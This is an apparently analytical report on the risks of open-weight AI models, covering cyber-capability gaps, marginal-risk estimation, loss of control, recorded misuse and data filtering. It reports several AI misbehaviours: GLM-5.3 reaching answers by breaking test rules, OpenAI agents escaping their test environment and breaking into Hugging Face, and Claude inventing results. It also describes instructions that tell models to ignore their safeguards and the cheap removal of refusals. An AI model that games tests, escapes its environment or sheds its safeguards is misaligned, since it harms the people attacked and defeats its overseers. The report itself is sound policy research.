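A capability gap measured in months may not show whether a model can finish an attack. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on all 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench. Models earn credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's computer. Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never achieved arbitrary code execution. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

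On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best proprietary models had done so in six and seven. Kimi K3 is therefore unreliable, but one success in ten may be enough for a criminal who can try many poorly defended networks.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of between four and five months over people with an open-weight model that could build complete attacks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Fasano and colleagues at the company describe it as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. Only trusted defenders received it, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai published the weights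 of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, and Fasano and colleagues found that it could also build an attack from start to finish without human help.

GLM-5.3 may have been worse than Mythos Preview at some things. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it six to seven months behind the best proprietary models on Epoch AI's hacking index in October. Some of its scores may also overstate its ability, since Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it reached correct answers in Irregular's tests by breaking the rules.

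The newest British results, from 8 December 2026, are in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which covers three new simulated networks with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, though neither completed AISI's hardest network. One of the three has antivirus software on every machine and no longer accepts weaker login methods. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded there in three of ten runs, at about $42 per successful run.

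*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. The model can still attack a network by other means, such as stolen passwords and badly configured machines, which may be why it did well in AISI's tests.

| Tester | Latest models in the comparison | Kind of task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
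| Lyptus Research | Early 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | June 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | June 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | June 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | June 2026 | Hacking, simulated network | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | November 2026 | Hacking, simulated networks | About 5 months |
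| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July, while open-weight models have become better at hacking. The danger can therefore grow even if the gap stays the same. An open-weight model six months behind could do little harm in 2023, but one six months behind in late 2026 can break into a small company's network.

The gap in biology is much harder to judge, because CAISI's biology questions tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer, not whether its answers were accurate. The model scored only a few points below the American models in general science, but general knowledge is a weak guide to whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, because that also takes practical laboratory skill.

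### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm expected with it minus the harm expected without it. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a step-by-step way to estimate it. The analyst first describes a threat, including who would carry it out, then asks how much of this harm already happens and how well existing defences cope. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that the open-weight model adds to what people could do with a search engine, a hired expert or another model. Finally, the analyst assesses how hard it would be to defend against the added risk and states what remains uncertain.

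Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix for its Firefox web browser before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix and find the flaw while users are still unprotected. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment in which GLM-5.3, on its own, turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. If a user opened the attacker's web page, the attacker could read their files and steal their saved passwords.

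The threat is a criminal with a few thousand dollars and no special knowledge of browsers. Some of the risk already existed, since the delay between a fix and its update was a known weakness that a skilled person could exploit. Existing defences work once the update arrives. The experiment is strong evidence that the model lowers the price and the skill required. It doesn't show how many criminals will use the model this way, or how many could have done the same with a proprietary model by bypassing its filters. Mozilla could send out updates sooner after publishing a fix, which would be far cheaper than policing everyone who has the weights.

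An example with invented numbers shows how to calculate the marginal risk. Without the release, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to break into small firms, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The yearly harm is 10,000 × 0.01 × $200,000 = $20 million. The release makes attacks cheaper, so attempts rise to 12,000. It also makes them more effective, which would raise the success rate to 1.5%, but security companies use the same model to find and fix flaws, which limits the rate to 1.2%. The yearly harm is now 12,000 × 0.012 × $200,000 = $28.8 million, so the marginal risk is $8.8 million a year.

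Suppose firms can bring the success rate back to 1% by spending $2 million a year on faster updates. The harm then falls to $24 million. The release costs the public $4 million in added harm and $2 million in defence, or $6 million. A government deciding whether to allow the release would weigh that cost against benefits such as cheaper software for everyone else.

The risk that a release adds depends on the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify the attacker's skill, money and time before they test. Otherwise a developer can test a model with novices and use the result to dismiss the danger from a trained team. A model's size also affects which attackers can run it privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for an ordinary computer, so running it privately takes money and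 expertise.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that the largest models mainly help well-funded attackers at first, but add that one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone. They therefore want developers to assess the most dangerous version such a team could make, and to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a proprietary one. Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI and Z.ai, and Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 three months before proposing these rules.

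### Choosing the baseline

Marginal risk also depends on what the analyst assumes would happen without the release. If two developers are about to publish equally capable models, each can truthfully say that the other's model would do the same damage, so its own release adds nothing. Yet together the two releases add the full $8.8 million in the example. Zhang notes that a shared baseline is often hard to establish, and Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with a baseline.

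The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that small increases in risk can also add up over time, even if each release looks acceptable. If each of 20 releases raises the risk by 5% compared with the day before, the final risk is 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 times what it was at the start.

Better defences can offset part of the increase. If they reduce the risk by 3% between releases, the risk after 20 releases is (1.05 × 0.97)²⁰ ≈ 1.44 times the original. To keep the risk constant, they would have to reduce it by about 4.8% each time. Some releases also add less than 5%. A model that is no better than one already available adds almost nothing, so the risk compounds only when releases bring new abilities or reach new people.

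Both problems come from measuring every release against a baseline that earlier releases have already raised. Also measuring each release against a baseline from a fixed date, such as January 2025, would show the accumulated change. Tse and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which the overall trend is reviewed periodically to see whether it calls for a different threshold.

They also propose basing the strictness of testing on how a model's capabilities compare with those of the best proprietary models. More capable releases would face the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while much less capable ones would need only simple checks. This saves effort on harmless models, but distance from the leading models is a poor measure of danger. If capabilities keep rising, a model well below the leaders in 2028 may be more dangerous than any model of 2026.

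### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI estimated the model's marginal risk by fine-tuning it for maximum capability in biology and hacking. For biology, the researchers trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat, with access to web browsing. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

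OpenAI then compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a proprietary model, and with other open-weight models. It did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" capability in both fields. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's own rules call for stronger safeguards. Compared with the other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it was not substantially more capable than the best of them. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

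If o3 is not dangerous enough to need special safeguards, a weaker model isn't either, whatever other models are available. The comparison with other open-weight models instead concerns marginal risk, so it would be reassuring even about a dangerous model, as long as equally dangerous ones were already public.

In the summer of 2025, there was hardly any gap between open-weight and proprietary models on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. According to Zhang, gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best proprietary model. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. However, a written test can't show whether a novice could do the work at a laboratory bench.

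OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss has held up well. Much more capable open-weight models have come out since, so withdrawing gpt-oss today would make little difference, even if it were possible. But OpenAI's reasoning no longer supports releasing the leading open-weight models. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model than o3. In biology, nobody has shown that the two are equal, but Zhang recounts that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer whose open-weight model performs at that level can't justify its release by comparing it with a proprietary model that everyone agrees is safe.

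GLM-5.3 would also have failed the second comparison for hacking. By Z.ai's own figures, it more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, a substantial advance on what was already public.

A test of this kind also becomes outdated as people learn to get more from the same weights. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further with much more computing power, and K3.1 Pro did better at every kind of work the company reported. The weights of Kimi K3 had been public since the end of July, so anyone with comparable resources and skill could have attempted the same. Few criminals have such resources, but the cost of a given improvement tends to fall. The performance OpenAI's researchers got out of gpt-oss in 2025 is therefore a minimum for what someone might get out of it later.

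### Loss of control

Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm, whereas in a loss of control, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they can't stop it. In a limited example from July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. With open weights, more people can run such agents, and the developer can't shut them down.

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that open-weight models add little to this danger. He reasons that hobbyists can't undermine a solution the big companies haven't found yet. If the companies do find one, their models will still be about six months ahead of the open-weight ones, and they could use these safe, more capable models to warn everyone and prepare a defence. He expects the balance between attack and defence to still favour the defenders when dangerous open-weight models arrive. He also points out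 that people with the weights of a strong model can use it but can't build a better one without vast computing power.

The measured gaps are mostly shorter than six months, but the argument depends less on their exact length than on how much more the leading models can do. At Lyptus Research's doubling time of 5.7 months, a six-month lead means the best proprietary models can handle tasks about twice as long as the best open-weight models can. If ability doubled every three months, the same lead would mean tasks four times as long. Defenders who can leave the work to AI would benefit from that larger advantage, but it wouldn't help a hospital that needs a year to replace its old computers.

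The counterargument is that nobody has a plan for using those six months. A warning would have to come from the companies, which have commercial reasons to keep quiet and no agreed definition of a serious loss of control. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the July intrusion only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. After a warning, every capable open-weight developer would have to stop publishing models, since a single public model would give everyone the same ability. If some refused, governments in several countries would have to pass and enforce restrictions within months.

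Research on controlling AI systems also mostly assumes that the operator wants to control them. With enough users, somebody will leave out the precautions or deliberately give an agent a reckless goal. In 2023, an anonymous developer instructed an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing. It ran on OpenAI's proprietary models, so a company's control over access doesn't prevent every such experiment. But OpenAI could have cut it off, which no one can do to a model running on a private computer.

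These are good reasons to doubt that companies and governments would use the lead well, but weaker reasons to expect the first serious loss of control to involve an open-weight model. The most capable systems are inside the proprietary companies, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions, and OpenAI's escaped agents came from there. The case for worrying about open-weight models is strongest for the period afterwards, when a company has learned to control its models but others run equally capable ones less carefully. Well-controlled models could then help contain the others, unless defence is much harder than attack, as it might be for an engineered disease.

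Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They would add it if such evidence appeared. However, they stress that developers can't observe how people use a published model, so an early failure on a private computer could easily go unrecorded.

The need for computing power limits the risk of loss of control more than the risk of misuse. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon, or a single break-in, needs very little. A system that tried to keep itself running and gather resources would need much more. At GLM-5.2's list price, 10,000 copies that each processed 100 million word fragments a week would cost $46 each, or $460,000 a week in total. Few private users could pay that without attracting attention, though a system that is good at hacking might steal the computing power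 instead.

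## How open-weight models are used and misused

The developer of an open-weight model can't count its users or see what they ask for, as a proprietary company can, because a downloaded copy sends nothing back. The evidence for premise 5 of the argument from incentives, that enough people use these models to do serious harm, therefore has to be indirect. It comes from download counts, marketplace traffic, a few official inquiries and the files that careless attackers leave behind.

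### Downloads and traffic

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open models. Total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million by March 2026. Chinese laboratories made seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in November and December 2025, according to longform.social's account of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026).

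Download counts don't show how many people use a model. An automatic testing system may download the same file every time it starts, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal download records, which go back to June 2020, with repeated downloads removed, and describes the public counts as less precise. Even a perfect count would miss copies that people share elsewhere and include files that nobody ever ran. Counts of derived models are also hard to interpret, because many of these models are only compressed versions of the original for smaller computers.

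Traffic figures measure actual use more closely. *State of AI* (2026) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (word fragments) that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one account. Open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic by late 2025, according to *2025 AI Ecosystem*, a summary of the study. The share handled by Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2% to nearly 30% in some weeks. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, describes a later snapshot in which open-weight models had reached 69.1%.

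Open-weight models' 69.1% share of tokens on OpenRouter doesn't measure their share of AI use worldwide. OpenRouter's data leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, large companies with their own contracts, and anyone who runs a model privately. Its customers are developers who compare prices and switch easily, which favours cheap models. A share of tokens can also differ greatly from a share of spending. If a million tokens cost $1 from an open-weight model and $10 from a proprietary one, 69.1% of the tokens would bring in only 18% of the money (69.1 ÷ (69.1 + 309)).

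Creative role-play accounted for over half of open-weight models' tokens in the OpenRouter study, followed by programming. Users may choose these models partly because many of them decline fewer requests. Role-play is mostly harmless, but the lawsuits against Character.AI concern alleged harm from the same activity. An open-weight companion could hurt a vulnerable user in the same way without anyone misusing it, and the user's family might not find a company to complain to.

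### Companies, hospitals and armies

The most detailed evidence about companies comes from Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) spent seven months investigating why American businesses adopt Chinese models, and obtained documents and briefings from three of those businesses.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

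DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that its staff had downloaded or tried models from at least six Chinese companies. It had used 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing for each. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid any Chinese developer. Spending figures can therefore reveal little about how widely companies use these models, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out.

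Airbnb, like the company that sold the dental clinic its appointment agent, has a commercial motive to prevent accidents, because it may lose a guest who gets bad advice.

Customers can't always tell which model they are using. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model but sold it under its own name. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Until then, businesses choosing Cursor could not take any weakness of Moonshot's model into account, because they didn't know Cursor used it.

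Hosting a model themselves also lets hospitals use it without sending patients' records to an outside company. Chen and Miao reported in 2025 that 90 large Chinese hospitals had deployed DeepSeek. Armies want the same privacy. The House committees found a Chinese military project that required four domestic companies' models on an offline network, and a July tender for a military cyber training centre that required DeepSeek. Scientists who host a model can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same weights. Little of this use appears in OpenRouter's figures, and download figures don't show whether a model went to a hospital or a hobbyist.

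### What the House chairmen concluded

The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on 20 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) sets out the report's five findings.

- American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year.
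- Companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. The highest American open-weight model came tenth in the latest ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.
- Much of China's apparent progress depends on American models. US agencies assessed in September that six leading Chinese developers had run distillation campaigns on an industrial scale, probably with their government's awareness.
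- Beijing uses free weights, state support and low prices to make other countries dependent on Chinese models, and has begun to collect on that dependence.
- The risks are growing. Some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request touched on politically sensitive subjects, and GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks.

According to the chairmen, testers reduced GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. A criminal group could easily afford that.

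The chairmen compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The evidence from companies supports only part of this comparison. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. Beijing can't turn off weights that Airbnb has already downloaded, although it could restrict later versions. The comparison is stronger for products like Composer 2, because customers can't replace a model if they don't know the product contains it.

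The chairmen make twelve recommendations, including an American programme to build open-weight models. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest functions of critical infrastructure, with a narrow procedure for exceptions. They propose an "AI bill of materials" so that buyers know which models a product contains. They also call for systematically testing Chinese models, sharing threat information and penalising illicit extraction.

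Most of these measures address a model's country of origin, not the publication of its weights. When the inquiry began, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) already grouped open-weight Chinese models with those offered through an API. A ban on federal use would protect agencies from hidden flaws but would not take the weights away from criminals. Someone could also remove the refusals from an American open-weight model as capable as GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars. The programme might reduce dependence on China without reducing misuse, and might even increase it.

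Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies and utilities will always "ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the outset. If he is right, a host's commercial motive for safety is weaker than Airbnb's position suggests. But Airbnb and DoorDash ran the models on computers they controlled. IANS says the committees accept this as a substantial protection against sending user data to China.

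### Models without refusals and criminal chatbots

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) collected 8,608 repositories of open-weight models that people had modified to stop them refusing requests. It tested 20 representative models with unsafe requests, such as those for election disinformation and criminal instructions. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. More than half of the repositories used a file format suited to home computers.

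Supply was also concentrated, with the top 5% of uploaders accounting for over 60% of downloads. A repository that wanted to make these models harder to find could therefore start with a few accounts, though their owners could move elsewhere. These figures don't measure what people do with the models they download, and a novelist who keeps getting refusals when writing a villain may want the same file as a fraudster.

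Some sellers advertise chatbots for crime, so the intended misuse is clear. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in 2023, and its seller said it was based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later products with the same name. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other used Grok through xAI's own service, with instructions to ignore its safeguards.

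The product built on Grok and the one built on a Mistral model would have looked much alike to a buyer. But xAI could close the seller's account as soon as it knew about it, whereas Mistral had no account to close. After each closure, the seller of the Grok version needed a new way to access the model, which adds cost and inconvenience but doesn't necessarily end the business.

### Malware that calls a model

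Some malicious programs send requests to a language model while they run. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described one called LameHug, which attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. It used a Qwen model to write commands to gather information from the victim's computer. The team linked the program, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

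Although Qwen is an open-weight model, the LameHug malware accessed it through Hugging Face's online service. The attackers gave up the main advantage of open weights for criminals, because Hugging Face could have seen the requests and blocked them. They may have had little choice, since a model of that size would be hard to install unnoticed on an official's laptop.

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University and had attacked nobody. Counts of AI malware can include experiments like this one as well as crimes, which is a reason to treat the counts with caution.

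Proprietary models have appeared in malware too. In November 2025 Google's threat researchers described PromptFlux, an experimental program that prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code to avoid detection. Google disabled the associated accounts and other resources. An attacker running an open-weight model on their own server would not have faced that obstacle, but would have had to keep the server running and hidden.

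### Sexual abuse material and open servers

Offenders also use AI to produce sexual abuse material. The best counts concern image generators, which are separate from language models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one forum in a month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal under British law. The charity warned that offenders could download what they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them. It identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

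Those figures cover only what people shared, and private production is probably much larger. But a proprietary service has also produced harm on this scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok alone produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. The two organisations used different definitions and methods, so the ratio of their figures would be meaningless. Open weights make such images harder to stop, because the police have to find each offender's computer, whereas xAI could have changed one service.

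Some evidence of how people use open-weight models to generate text comes from systems that their owners mistakenly left open to the internet. In 2025, the security company UpGuard found about 400 such systems, some of which leaked users' messages. In one day it collected 952 messages containing 108 role-play scenarios, five of which involved children. The messages show that some such use occurs where no company can see and report it, but they came from too few servers to show how common it is.

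In a larger search for open servers, SentinelLABS and Censys, which study internet threats, found about 175,000 computers in 130 countries over 293 days that let strangers use models through Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. Nearly half advertised the ability to use tools, so a stranger could do more with them than generate text. At least 201 had standing instructions for the model to ignore its safety training.

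A stranger who uses a server left open to the public pays nothing, and the traces lead to the server's owner. The owner may be a small business that never meant to host a public service and has no filters or monitoring. Neither the developer nor the user's identity can help explain the misuse afterwards. The problem is among the easier ones to reduce, because the owners would benefit from closing off access and need only change a setting.

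### Attacks with automated tools

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest financial firms. The House chairmen present the case as an early warning about Chinese open-weight models. The files that the attacker left unprotected offer mixed evidence for that view.

The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker who targeted South Korean banks used ARTEX, a Chinese program that directs AI agents through a penetration test (an attack that companies commission on themselves to find weaknesses). ARTEX relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the proprietary Grok 4.6 in sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run on other companies' models. It adds that the attacker asked Claude to help find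 Telegram groups where stolen data is sold. *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that nobody has said which model powered the remaining Claude Code sessions.

According to CrowdStrike, the attacker probably rented DeepSeek's model through a reseller, a business that buys and resells access to models, rather than downloading it. The reseller could in principle have noticed the requests. Publishing the weights still mattered because it lets any number of companies offer the same model, including ones that don't ask customers what they use it for.

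*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that Shinhan Bank counted about 25,000 people affected by the cyberattacks, with names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits exposed. KB Kookmin Bank counted 119, Hana Bank 89 and Yegaram Savings Bank about 40,000. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that by 14 October South Korea's financial regulator had attributed breaches at 16 firms, with around 100,000 exposed records, to suspected AI agents. Police had not established whether one person or an organised group was behind the attacks.

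The banks' own defences were part of the problem. Regulators reviewed 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130 of them. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission admitted that the official response had been inadequate even in some very basic areas.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre sees the same pattern elsewhere. Its 24 November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns automated attack tools of this kind. The agency has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It names ARTEX as the tool attracting most attention, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use it.

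The agency thinks attackers can now work more quickly, persistently and cheaply by combining these tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The passage, quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), also says that none of the weaknesses are new. The tools do not give attackers abilities that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The attacks are noisy and so fairly easy to detect, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of those the agency has seen.

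As evidence of marginal risk, this shows that attackers are making more attempts and spending less on each, but not that open-weight models have enabled attacks that were previously impossible. Many organisations have survived so far only because nobody had the time to look for their mistakes, so a large increase in attempts can still do great damage.

The agency does not say how much of the rise is due to open models and how much to resellers. Even that breakdown wouldn't neatly separate open-weight from proprietary models, because resellers can offer both. In South Korea, one probably supplied DeepSeek. In the winter of 2024–25, Microsoft sued a group that had used customers' stolen credentials to access OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud and had sold that access to others. An attacker with such a supplier can use proprietary models almost as cheaply and anonymously as open-weight ones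 until the company notices.

### Recorded misuse of proprietary services

The companies that sell proprietary models have published many detailed cases of misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. In other cases, North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep jobs at American technology companies under false identities, and someone with little programming skill used it to produce ransomware to sell.

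In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more ambitious operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The attackers used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the work. The group got Claude to help by posing as a legitimate security company. Claude sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work. Anthropic closed the accounts and informed the affected organisations.

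The model's training did not stop the operation, but the company discovered it from its records and could shut down the accounts. If the same group had used a private copy of an equally capable open-weight model, it could have continued, and perhaps nobody would have learned the group's methods. Open-weight models of 2025 were less capable, which may be why a state-backed group risked using an American company's service.

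OpenAI's reports cover influence campaigns as well as hacking. In October 2026 it said it had banned accounts belonging to a Russian and an Iranian operation. The Russian operators had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents, and officials felt obliged to deny some of the resulting stories. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed close to 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted little notice.

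Much of this would have been possible without AI, and an open-weight model could write comments or articles. The false research centre required money and people. OpenAI's bans took a convenient tool away from these operators, but they could have replaced it within hours, and OpenAI can't tell whether they did.

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face with no malicious user involved, so the break-in counts as harm from proprietary models but not as misuse of them.

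### Why the records are hard to compare

Proprietary models probably account for more published cases of misuse than open-weight models do, but their misuse is also easier to detect. A proprietary company sees every request to its service and can search for suspicious ones. When someone misuses a downloaded model, the evidence stays on that person's computer unless the police seize it or the person leaves it exposed, as the attacker in South Korea did.

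Invented figures show how much this can distort the comparison. Suppose people misuse each kind of model 1,000 times in a year. The proprietary companies notice 20% of their cases and publish a tenth of those, so the public hears of 20. Investigators identify the model in only 0.5% of the open-weight cases, so the public hears of 5. Proprietary models then seem to be misused four times as often, although the true numbers are equal. Even if open-weight misuse tripled to 3,000 cases, the public would hear of only 15, still fewer than the 20 for proprietary models.

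Other biases work in the opposite direction. A company has commercial reasons to keep quiet about its failures, as Strauss and colleagues argue, and it can't publish what its monitoring misses. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose which cases to describe, and a case in which the company caught a spy is more appealing to publish than one in which it learned of a fraud from the newspapers. Security companies sell protection, so they have reason to announce alarming new malware early, as ESET did with PromptLock.

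Whether a case of misuse becomes publicly known also depends on the type of misuse. Hacking victims hire investigators, who may find out which model was involved, but a fake review or a cruel message seldom leads to an investigation. The cases missing from the public record are therefore probably those in which each victim loses little or nobody learns that a model was involved. Someone who asks a privately run model for advice on making a weapon and then fails to make it would also leave no public trace.

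Counting how often people misuse a model would not show how much harm it causes, because ten thousand crude scam messages may do less damage than one break-in at a hospital. Proprietary models also have so many users that a large number of cases could reflect a low rate of misuse. Nobody knows how many people use open-weight models, so nobody can calculate their rate of misuse.

In 2023, Seger and colleagues could only forecast the danger of open-weight models, but criminals have since used them in real attacks with thousands of victims. Proprietary models have contributed to equally serious attacks, including the most sophisticated ones recorded through 2025. This is consistent with proprietary models being more capable, though it may partly reflect better records of their misuse. Since the release of GLM-5.3, attackers have less reason to accept a proprietary company's monitoring to get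 a stronger model.

Attackers also seem willing to use either kind of model. The seller of a criminal chatbot could choose between Mixtral and Grok, and the attacker in South Korea used open-weight and proprietary models in the same campaign. This makes it hard to attribute the damage to one kind, because without DeepSeek's model the attacker might have relied on Grok, and vice versa. Better safeguards on proprietary services will also push some misuse towards open-weight models, where it no longer appears in the companies' reports. A fall in published cases could then mean that misuse has moved rather than declined.

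For a fairer comparison, investigators could start with a sample of breaches and record which models the attackers used, whoever made them, and how the attackers got access to those models. CrowdStrike did roughly this in South Korea, working back from the breached banks to the attacker's files. One campaign isn't enough to establish a ratio, but a national agency such as the NCSC, which hears about incidents across many sectors, could collect enough cases to estimate one.

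## Safeguards that an open-weight model can carry

Anyone can cheaply remove an open-weight model's refusals, because the knowledge they were meant to withhold is still in the weights. A lasting safeguard has to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, make it hard to recover, or confine it to a part of the model that the developer doesn't publish. Researchers have tried all three approaches, with the best results so far in biology.

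### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Models pick up most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Pretraining data filtering removes documents about a dangerous subject before this stage. An attacker who fine-tunes the model then has no hidden knowledge to uncover and has to teach it the subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the method on biology related to weapons. They used a language model to list specialist terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for those terms with a simple program. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking and were kept. A small classifier scored the rest and discarded those above a set threshold. The filtering used about 0.83% as much computation as training the language model.

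The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. The strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

The standard test of this kind of knowledge is easy to game. It offers four answers per question, and always choosing the longest scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that models could guess, and made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores in other subjects did not drop.

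The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

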